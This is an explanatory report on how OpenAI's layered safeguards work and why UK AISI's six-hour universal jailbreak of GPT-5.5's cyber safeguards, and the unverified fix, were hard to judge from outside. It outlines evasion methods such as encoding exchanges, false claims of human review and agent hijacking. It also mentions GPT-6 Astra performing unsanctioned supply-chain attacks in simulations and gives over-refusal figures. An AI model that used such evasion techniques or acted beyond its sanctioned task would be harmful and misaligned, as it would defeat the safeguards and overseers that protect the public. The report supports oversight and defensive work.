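# Safeguard updates at frontier AI developers and the problem of verifying them from outside

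## What are safeguards, and who tests them from outside?

Safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes to stop people from using its models for serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rarely rely on a single measure. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, runs other programs that monitor the answers, and restricts or bans accounts that show signs of misuse. Together, these measures make up the safeguard stack.

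Every safeguard stack has weaknesses, so developers bring in people to attack it before a release and then repair what the attackers break. Until someone outside the company tests the repaired version, everyone else has only the company's word that the repairs work. A British government institute broke the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work, and in April 2026 OpenAI reported that the outside check of the repaired version had failed.

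That report appeared in a system card, the document in which a developer publicly describes a model's testing and safeguards. System cards are the main public source on the subject. OpenAI also keeps a fuller internal version of its safeguards report and omits from the public version anything that might help an attacker.

### One request on its way through the stack

Suppose a user asks a model to search a company's live servers for unknown weaknesses and chain them into a working break-in, with no sign that the company has agreed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describe what happens next. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest.

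The first safeguard a request reaches is the model's own training. OpenAI trained these models to refuse malicious cyber work but keep helping with debugging, security education and human-led searches for flaws in code. On difficult test cases drawn from real traffic, GPT-5.5 followed the policy 92.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 98.1%. Refusal training therefore fails on some hard cases even without a skilled attacker, and skilled attackers look for wording that makes it fail more often.

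If the wording works and Sol or Terra starts to answer, activation classifiers check the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. They look for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. When they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the content is harmful, the answer ends; otherwise, the text resumes. According to OpenAI's help pages, users of Codex, its coding tool, see a notice about additional safety checks, followed by either the rest of the answer or the message "This content can't be shown". This layer was new in July. GPT-5.5 launched without it, Luna does not have it, and OpenAI reserves it for higher-risk uses on Sol and Terra.

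Two further monitors scan the messages in every conversation. The first, a fast topical classifier, checks whether text concerns cybersecurity or, in GPT-5.6, biology and chemistry, but does not judge whether it is harmful. A break-in request concerns cybersecurity, so the classifier passes it to the second monitor, a reasoning model that OpenAI calls the safety reasoner. The safety reasoner compares the response with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks any response that falls into a high-risk category.

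On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 test set, this two-tier system flagged 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples and 94.8% of the biological ones. It missed about one cyber example in five, which shows why OpenAI needs its other layers of safeguards. The misses are less worrying because OpenAI filled the set with borderline and difficult cases, and the figures don't include what the other layers catch.

The layers described so far work within a single conversation. The next layer, account-level enforcement, responds to repeated attempts across conversations. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. It may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, cut off the most advanced cyber capabilities, or ban the user. Repeated risky requests can also trigger the additional check on everything the account sends to Sol or Terra, including questions unrelated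 to security.

Suppose the user is a security professional whom the company has hired to attack its servers. Refusing to help this person also does harm, because the weaknesses stay unrepaired. For such cases, OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies users' identities and then allows them more help. OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the highest-risk help.

### What "configuration" means

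Each of these layers has versions and settings of its own, and OpenAI can change one without touching the rest.

| Layer | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The checkpoint (the saved version of the model) and how much it refuses |
| Activation classifiers | Whether the model has them at all; their training and tuning, which OpenAI does separately for each model |
| Topical classifier | Its version: GPT-5.6 runs an updated form of the one in GPT-5.5 |
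| Safety reasoner | The wording of the policy and the categories that lead to a block |
| Account enforcement | The risk thresholds, which vary by product |
| Trusted access | The approved person, project, model and product |

Prompts and routing are also safeguards, although neither is a layer. Prompts are the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's words. Routing is the choice of which model receives a request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers from the time of the earlier model GPT-5.3-Codex, mentions notices that tell users when the system has rerouted their requests. These users may send a question to one model and get an answer from another.

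A configuration is the exact combination of model checkpoint, safeguard components, thresholds, policy text, prompts, routing and account settings used to answer a request. A model's name does not identify the configuration, which can also vary by product. For example, the safeguards in OpenAI's programming interface (API) differ from those in Codex, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

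Test results also depend on which safeguards were active. The jailbreak scores near the front of the GPT-5.6 card come from the model alone, without the classifiers that guard it in production, so they understate the strength of the full set of safeguards. A good score for the full set, however, is weak evidence about an account or product that lacks some of those safeguards.

### Why one user gets help and another does not

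The same model can behave very differently for two people because their accounts give them different configurations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares ordinary access with Daybreak Blue, a level of access for approved defenders. On tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working demonstration that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

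Each approval covers only a particular person or service, in a particular workspace or project, using a particular model in a particular product. Knowing the model's technical name is not enough to get in. The access that approval gives is also limited. On a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%.

OpenAI can also make safeguards stricter for particular accounts. It trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which rules out most of the dual-use work (work with both defensive and offensive uses) that the standard policy allows. *Path to Astra* (2026), an OpenAI post from two days before the release, says that the company applies a more conservative boundary of this kind to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. The same prompt can therefore get three different results, all intended, depending on whether it comes from a higher-risk,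 ordinary or approved account. An outside tester whose account OpenAI has flagged or approved is not testing the safeguards that most of the public will encounter.

### Red-teaming and universal jailbreaks

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its owner can fix the weakness. Red-teamers who test safeguards look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help it should withhold. Most jailbreaks are narrow and get one forbidden answer but fail on the next request. A universal jailbreak is a single attack method that works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

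OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks because of its threat model, in which a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with an AI model. OpenAI argues that if every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker needs exponentially more resources.

Suppose an attack takes a hundred steps, each needing a fresh trick that works nine times in ten. The chance of a hundred successes in a row is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. But this assumes that a single failure ends the attack. An attacker who can retry needs about 111 attempts on average to get through all the steps, which is hardly a deterrent. Deterrence therefore depends on account enforcement that penalizes failures, for example by closing the account. A universal jailbreak lets the attacker avoid most of those failures.

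The danger of a jailbreak also depends on whether the model stays as capable as before, since some jailbreaks degrade a model's answers so much that they are useless. OpenAI tested this with the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found against GPT-5.6 Sol. It switched off blocking and ran the model on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Sol solved 83.0% of them with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance.

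In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI prioritizes reusable attacks but also tracks one-off failures that would help with an important step towards severe harm.

OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. UK AISI, the British institute that tested GPT-5.5, has reported finding them in every system it had tested. It has also reported that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. This is why testers report how many hours they spent as well as whether they succeeded.

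### The outside testers

Two government bodies and several private organisations do most of this testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the release of the system card, which does not name them. The Astra card names SecureBio, which checked whether the biological safeguards refused harmful requests and let harmless ones through.

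A government test of a model does not necessarily test its safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from May 2026, said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such models is the right way to learn what a model could do in the worst case, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would have stopped it. Both institutes have also tested safeguards. OpenAI has described joint red-teaming with them of its protections against biological misuse.

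How much a tester can learn depends on the degree of access:

- **Black-box access** lets the tester send requests and see only what an ordinary user would see.
- **Grey-box access** adds a view of some internals, such as the labels that classifiers assign or the wording of the policy.
- **White-box access** opens the system itself, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its activations and the code around it.

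The developer decides which of these a tester gets, if any. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their work with the two government institutes as voluntary. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the two companies provided non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. CAISI works under agreements with developers. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them.

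Governments can also delay outside testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a *Politico* story summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). An unnamed senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, UK AISI can retest a model shortly before release only if the developer consents and American authorities have finished their own tests.

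The public sees private firms' findings on OpenAI's safeguards largely as summaries in OpenAI's own system cards. UK AISI's findings appear there too, but the institute also publishes under its own name. For example, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test that AISI ran before Astra's release. AISI turned the cyber classifiers off for this test, so the results describe the model's behavior but don't show how strong the full set of safeguards is.

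CAISI's position is less settled. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter that discussed the reported pause and urged the administration to let CAISI publish. NIST lists later CAISI items from the summer on joint research with UK AISI and on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI can test these models without the developer's permission because anyone can download their weights.

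## What happened when the UK institute tested GPT-5.5?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and published the system card the same day. In four sentences near the end of the card, OpenAI reports that UK AISI tested the model's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak. The attack produced prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. It also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model uses tools to complete a task over many steps. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop.

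OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguard stack. UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, because of what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue in the version provided". OpenAI says it remains committed to working with the institute on safeguards.

These safeguards mattered a good deal because GPT-5.5 was unusually good at hacking for a model that anyone could buy. One of UK AISI's separate hacking tests simulates a 32-step break-in to a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, on a network without active defenders, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. No model had completed it before Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking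 powers* (2026).

Anthropic let only a small group use Mythos, but OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, starting with paying users of ChatGPT and Codex, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026). OpenAI relied on its safeguards to block most of those users from the model's most dangerous abilities.

### What the four sentences establish

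The state of the safeguards before the updates is fairly clear. One method worked on every query OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI presumably chose requests that it wanted its safeguards to stop. So UK AISI had found more than an obscure gap in the policy. However, OpenAI doesn't give the number of queries, and success on all of ten would be weaker evidence than success on all of several hundred.

The six-hour figure is harder to interpret. It measures how long the attack took to develop, and anyone who later obtains a universal jailbreak can use it without repeating that work. But OpenAI doesn't report how many experts worked on it or what access they had. Testers who can see classifier labels, which criminals can't, quickly learn which wording gets through. If UK AISI had this kind of grey-box access, an equally skilled criminal would probably need more than six hours.

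OpenAI also did not publish a measure of how much the answers would have helped an attacker. The jailbreak's success in agentic settings suggests that GPT-5.5 remained coherent over several steps, but this is only weak evidence of how useful the answers would have been.

The passage establishes very little about the safeguards after the updates. UK AISI reached no finding on whether the fix worked. OpenAI doesn't name the layers it changed or report having tried UK AISI's attack on the new version itself. The April card also has no statement like the one in the July card for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI wrote that it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported against that model.

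### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI has not explained what the configuration issue was, but a configuration error can make a test uninformative whether an attack succeeds or fails. One guess is that one of the classifiers was switched off in the version UK AISI received. A successful attack on that version would not show that the released product was vulnerable. Another guess is that the version blocked far more than the product would, in which case an attack that failed in the test might still work on the product.

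It is also unclear when anyone noticed the problem, as OpenAI gives no dates for the original test, the updates or the failed check. OpenAI knew by 23 April, when it reported the problem in the card. If it had known for a week, it had time to send a corrected version, and repeating the attack should take less than the six hours it took to invent. If it found out on the last evening, a retest would probably have meant delaying the launch.

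OpenAI doesn't say whether it offered UK AISI a corrected version, before or after the release. After the release, the institute could also have tried its old attack on the public product, as any customer could, but neither side has said whether it did.

OpenAI gives only a general explanation for going ahead with the release. It says its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such risks, found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised them, drawing on an internal version of the safeguards report. OpenAI doesn't say whether the group knew that the outside check had failed or, if it did, how much weight it gave to the missing evidence.

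### The attacks that OpenAI did report blocking

After the passage on UK AISI, OpenAI describes other external red-teaming campaigns without naming the testers. The testers tried to get past the safety reasoner with prompts for high-severity cyber misuse, some in longer agentic tasks. According to OpenAI, the campaigns helped confirm that later configurations better resisted previously observed jailbreak strategies. It adds that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns".

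The last three words limit OpenAI's claim. Suppose the campaigns had produced twenty verified jailbreaks and the launch configuration blocked all twenty. OpenAI's sentence would be true whether or not the configuration also blocked UK AISI's attack, which would be the twenty-first. A fix for one of the campaigns' jailbreaks might also have stopped UK AISI's attack if the two were similar, but OpenAI doesn't say that they were.

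Even among the campaigns' own attacks, the claim covers only jailbreaks that someone had verified and rated as high-severity. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks the campaigns found or how many met those criteria. The test OpenAI describes essentially repeats attacks already reported, and the claim leaves open whether anyone searched for new attacks on the final version. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the outside testers or its own staff ran the last check.

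OpenAI's account of its biological safeguards is a little more informative because it shows which layer caught the attacks. Expert red-teamers got the model itself to fail, but the safety reasoning classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. In UK AISI's attack on the cyber safeguards, the prohibited content got through, and OpenAI does not say which layer, if any, would now stop it.

The claim about the launch configuration is still some evidence in OpenAI's favour. It suggests that the company was fixing what its testers found and checking its fixes against known attacks. A company that does this for one group of testers probably tries to do it for another. But UK AISI had an attack that worked on every query, and rerunning it was the obvious way to find out whether the fix stopped it.

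### Where some press accounts put the fault

UK AISI published its own account on 30 April, a week after the release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises that account in much the same terms as OpenAI's, reporting that a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The summary does not say that the issue was in the product the public was using.

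Among other outlets, The Decoder wrote of a configuration issue "in the deployed version", and DigitalToday, relaying a report by the Japanese outlet CoinPost, blamed one "in the deployment environment". OpenAI wrote "in the version provided". Because that phrase appears in a sentence about what UK AISI was unable to check, it most naturally means the version provided to UK AISI.

If the configuration fault had been in the deployed product, OpenAI would have released GPT-5.5 with safeguards that were not set up as intended, and any user might have benefited from the mistake. A fault in the test version means that the test did not produce the intended evidence. The product might have had the same fault, but neither OpenAI's wording nor the summary of UK AISI's account gives any reason to think so.

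The Decoder's subheading also said the jailbreak had bypassed every safeguard. OpenAI reported only that the attack worked on every query OpenAI had supplied. Nothing in OpenAI's passage suggests that UK AISI tested safeguards such as account reviews and bans.

### The critics, and the case for OpenAI

Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release: "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." He did not call GPT-5.5 dangerous, and he accepted that the updated safeguards might hold and that monitoring users and banning accounts gave some extra protection. He objected that private companies make the final decision and have no obligation to listen to the testers they invite, and he made the same criticism of Anthropic.

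OpenAI chose the outside testers for the external campaigns, did not name them and summarised their results itself. This limits how much evidence the campaigns gave the public beyond OpenAI's own account. Hashim was right on the particular question of UK AISI's attack.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more pessimistic about the fix. In *GPT 5.5*, he argued that if UK AISI could break the safeguards in six hours, a team of similar skill should now be able to do it in "modestly more than six hours". He thought OpenAI had probably patched the easiest weaknesses and that others would remain. He still saw some use in safeguards, because making misuse annoying enough deters most people most of the time.

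Mowshowitz's estimate is a rule of thumb, and he had no test of the new version to base it on. A thorough redesign could have increased the effort needed for an attack by much more than he assumed. But the institute later found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, which makes his guess look reasonable. If he is right, a successful replay test in April would have been less reassuring than Hashim's complaint implies, because it would have shown only that one known attack no longer worked.

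One point in OpenAI's favour is its candour. The company let a government institute attack its safeguards, published the embarrassing result on release day and admitted that the check of the fix had failed. It could have written only that it had updated the safeguards after outside testing, and few readers would have noticed the omission. OpenAI reported the gap first, though it deserves somewhat less credit because UK AISI's own publication would probably have revealed it a week later.

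Account-level enforcement might also stop an attacker partway through a long attack, even if the jailbreak worked. But account reviews depend on what the monitors flag, so a jailbreak that the monitors miss may delay or prevent a review. OpenAI does not report whether its monitors flagged any of UK AISI's attack.

The promise of further work is the weakest part of the case. OpenAI committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards in general, but gave no date and did not mention testing GPT-5.5 again. When it repeated the commitment for GPT-5.6, it made it more definite by adding "including additional testing of this model".

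### Has anyone retested the fix since?

No public statement that anyone retested the GPT-5.5 fix has turned up, in OpenAI's later documents or among UK AISI's publications.

The first chance to report one came on 24 April, the day after the release, when OpenAI (2026) updated the card to describe safeguards for the API. The additions include a field in which a business customer can identify each of its end users, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the whole application. OpenAI left the paragraph on UK AISI unchanged.

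OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 4 May, covers a less capable sibling model but also includes new figures for GPT-5.5. On a set of hard synthetic biology prompts, GPT-5.5's trained refusals were enough 81.3% of the time, and the model and its monitors together succeeded 94.9% of the time. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reported scores only for the model without its monitors. Those scores can't show whether the updated safeguards would stop UK AISI's attack, and a combined score on ordinary test prompts wouldn't have shown this either.

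Three days later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described how the model behaves at different access levels. In one example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web programming library. With ordinary access, the system flags the request or the model declines and offers safer help. An approved defender gets the exploit. The example shows how the safeguards treat a plain request from a user who isn't trying to trick them. OpenAI doesn't mention UK AISI, the jailbreak or a retest in the post.

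The July card for GPT-5.6 covers UK AISI's work on that model only. As of 26 October 2026, the institute's blog listed its evaluation of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities and many later projects, but no post whose title or summary announced a retest of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

UK AISI may have repeated the attack, on a corrected test version or on the public product, and shared the result only with OpenAI. OpenAI could then have fixed whatever still failed, but the result would not have helped the people who had to decide in April how far to trust the release, or anyone who has since tried to judge the fix from published evidence.

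## How do developers change safeguards after a red-team finding?

OpenAI did not say which layers it changed after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a fuller account of how such repairs work, covering earlier testing of safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI began that testing in May 2025 and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, and the August launch of GPT-5. The institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

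After each red-team report, the developer reproduces the attack, decides how serious it is and picks a safeguard layer to change. It then checks that the change hasn't broken anything else, releases it and watches for new attacks.

### Report and reproduction

UK AISI could take a finding straight to OpenAI's technical staff. The system card for ChatGPT Agent lists less direct sources: social media monitoring, a bug bounty (a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) and the detection of jailbreaks in real traffic. A rapid remediation team handles findings from all three.

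Researchers without personal contacts at a developer can struggle to report their findings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

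Once a report reaches the right team, the team checks whether it can reproduce the attack and whether the safeguards missed it. Before GPT-5's release, for example, biologists hired by OpenAI reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for developing a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

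UK AISI's findings were more serious. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks. It first found them against o3, an older model with an earlier set of safeguards. The same attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, which suggests that the weaknesses carried over between the products.

### Triage

Triage means deciding which findings need a repair and how urgently. In a separate ChatGPT Agent campaign, expert red-teamers made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. For each of the 16, OpenAI either patched the weakness or decided, after manual review, that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many of the 16 it patched.

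For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack worked on several prohibited requests, then ran it on longer tests such as CyberGym. It gave the highest priority to attacks that kept working through long agentic tasks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists four factors for deciding how to respond to a jailbreak: whether it is publicly known, how universal and capability-preserving it is, what each possible response would require, and how the response would affect legitimate users. Two equally dangerous jailbreaks may therefore be fixed at different speeds if one is circulating online or is easier to fix.

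Developers grade the severity of red-team findings themselves, usually against criteria that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a company proud of its safeguards has a reason to understate a successful attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In its experience, the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are and set their own timetables for updates.

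A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle. Anthropic has started to develop one for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand, a trade publication. Someone would still have to apply a common scale, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to do it.

### Choosing what to change

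OpenAI sorts the repairs from the UK AISI campaign into product engineering, policy enforcement and classifier training.

Product engineering fixes change the software around the model. They can help when a message never reaches the monitor, a problem that training a better monitor won't solve. UK AISI found ways to get malicious content into or out of an OpenAI product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI blocked them by changing the product's configuration.

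OpenAI gives no example of a policy enforcement fix, but its phrase "policy enforcement implementation fixes" suggests that the written rule was sound and the system applied it badly. For instance, the safety reasoner might put a response in the correct high-risk category, but the surrounding code might fail to block that category.

Developers can train a monitor's classifier to detect attacks it missed. UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors, some by hand and some with automated attacks. OpenAI used the set to improve the monitors and to evaluate them.

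OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reports led to each kind of repair. The kind matters when judging a fix, because closing a gap in the software should stop every attack that used it, while a retrained classifier may still miss a reworded version of the attack it was trained on.

### Patching an attack or redesigning the defence

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar campaign. Anthropic's main defence against its models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several successive versions to attack, including versions guarding Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released. The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. They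 could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and they were in daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases.

Some of the weaknesses needed only a patch. For example, an attacker could get past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. But the testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers didn't detect. Anthropic decided that patching this one attack would leave similar attacks possible, so it restructured its safeguards instead.

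Later work at Anthropic gives an idea of how much effort a redesign can take. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement for a design in which one classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output on its own. Attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run.

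To reduce the compute needed, the team put a lighter classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the heavier one. It then turned to linear probes, simple detectors that reuse numbers the model already computes. The final system screened all traffic with a probe and used less than a fortieth as much compute as the first exchange classifier. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and a company can't fit all this development and testing into the last week before a launch.

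### Regression checks, release and monitoring

A change meant to improve one thing can make another worse. This is called a regression, and it can let an old attack work again. To catch such regressions, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent's safety reasoner on hard examples, including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

Another kind of change shifts the balance between refusing too much and refusing too little. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data on biology requests where earlier models had misjudged what to refuse. In OpenAI's tests of the model without its monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. On the most severe prompts, however, its rate of safe answers fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, so a developer would need both figures to judge the change.

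Developers don't always finish repairs before they release a product. When OpenAI published the ChatGPT Agent card, it had patched UK AISI's seven attacks but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing. OpenAI published GPT-5's card while it was still patching a UK AISI jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards. It argued that anyone developing this jailbreak in practice would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. OpenAI also put off fixing some weaknesses found by FAR.AI until after deployment.

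After release, the developer looks for attacks that the testers missed. Anthropic runs extra classifiers on conversations afterward, which can be more accurate than the live ones because they don't have to work in real time. In 2025 it offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks and paid outside firms to search forums and black markets for them. When the developer finds a new attack, it starts the cycle again.

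### How repeated access let UK AISI judge the improvement

OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full moderation system "substantially strengthened over the course of the collaboration". Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks that evaded the full system, and it triggered many moderation flags while developing them.

A single test can show how long experts took to break one version, but not whether the next version is harder to break. UK AISI attacked successive versions, so it could compare the effort each one took. Its testers knew the system better each time, which should have made attacks easier to find. Attacks became harder to find instead, which is good evidence that the safeguards had improved.

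UK AISI also saw OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before deciding. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that the institute could probe parts of the stack separately, and built custom configurations in response to the institute's findings. This access helps testers work out which layer stopped an attack, and therefore which layer a repair has strengthened.

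The judgement is limited because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testing, so UK AISI saw the flags pile up but did not have to work around a ban. OpenAI tested its enforcement separately on two days of other red-team traffic, and its staff reviewed and banned the accounts of every active tester. This shows that the process can work, but not how quickly it would catch a patient attacker who spreads the work across many accounts.

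"Substantially strengthened" also describes a change rather than a level of safety, and UK AISI still had a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards when GPT-5's system card came out. OpenAI published the wording in its own post. On the same day, AISI published a short statement that directed readers to the post and gave no results of its own. AISI would probably have objected to a serious misstatement, but outsiders can't check the before-and-after comparison.

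### CAISI's findings and a one-day fix

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 concerned a different danger, attacks on the product's own users. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could, in certain circumstances, let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the AI agent follows as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

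OpenAI doesn't say which part of the chain it repaired. Conventional software flaws are often quick to fix once found, and removing one necessary link would have stopped this attack. Making the agent resist hijacking in general would take much more work, and the one-day repair probably didn't attempt it.

OpenAI doesn't report that CAISI retested the fix. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a brief statement that refers readers to the two companies' posts, doesn't mention a retest either. CAISI could easily have tried the chain again, because it had been attacking the released product, but there is no public record that it did.

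### Why fixes arrive late and keep moving

How long a fix takes depends on which layer of safeguards needs changing. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days without major changes to the overall system, but that a new defence or architecture takes weeks to months. Developers can change written instructions even faster. For example, GPT-5.6 gets its rules on when to ask for a user's confirmation from a standing message that OpenAI can update rapidly. Activation classifiers take longer to change because each model needs its own.

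Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports both positions, since it fixed some problems with a quick patch but had to rebuild the defence to fix others. Slow repairs are a poor reason to refuse reports, though, because the longer a repair takes, the earlier a developer needs to start it.

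Many red-team findings arrive shortly before launch, largely because testers need a nearly finished system to attack. Each fix then gives them a new system to test, so the next finding comes even later. A developer can respond by delaying the release, launching with a known weakness, or choosing a crude fix that it can refine afterwards.

Delay after a launch can also prompt government intervention. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, to the public in June 2026, and researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke it within days. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then withdrew the model from the public altogether and updated its classifiers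 before bringing it back.

### The cost in blocked legitimate requests

The quickest blunt fix is to block more messages. A classifier typically gives each message a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks it. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless work.

OpenAI said that it had put safety first with ChatGPT Agent and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. On a deliberately difficult test set, the agent's safety reasoner caught 83.8% of the dangerous biology content, but about 35% of what it flagged was not in the dangerous categories.

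Because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, most of the exchanges a safeguard blocks can be legitimate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and that the redesigned system flagged 0.05% in a trial on real traffic. Suppose that 100 out of a million exchanges are attacks and that both systems catch all of them. The older system would block 3,800 exchanges, 3,700 of them legitimate, and the newer one would block 500, 400 of them legitimate. A redesign can therefore reduce the number of legitimate exchanges blocked without letting more attacks through, which moving a threshold can't do.

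OpenAI chose to start with strict cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. They block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the additional blocked activity came from criminals and how much from security professionals. Readers can't conclude from this figure that the safeguards stop ten times as many attacks, or that a skilled attacker with a universal jailbreak would have any more trouble than before.

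OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards inconvenience harmless users. In ChatGPT and Codex, it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. That is enough for much everyday work but less useful to a defender who needs the strongest model. OpenAI also plans to keep reducing the impact on legitimate users as it learns from real-world use, while keeping the safeguards robust. It therefore expected to adjust the strict launch-day settings while the public was already using the model.

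## How can the tested version differ from the released one?

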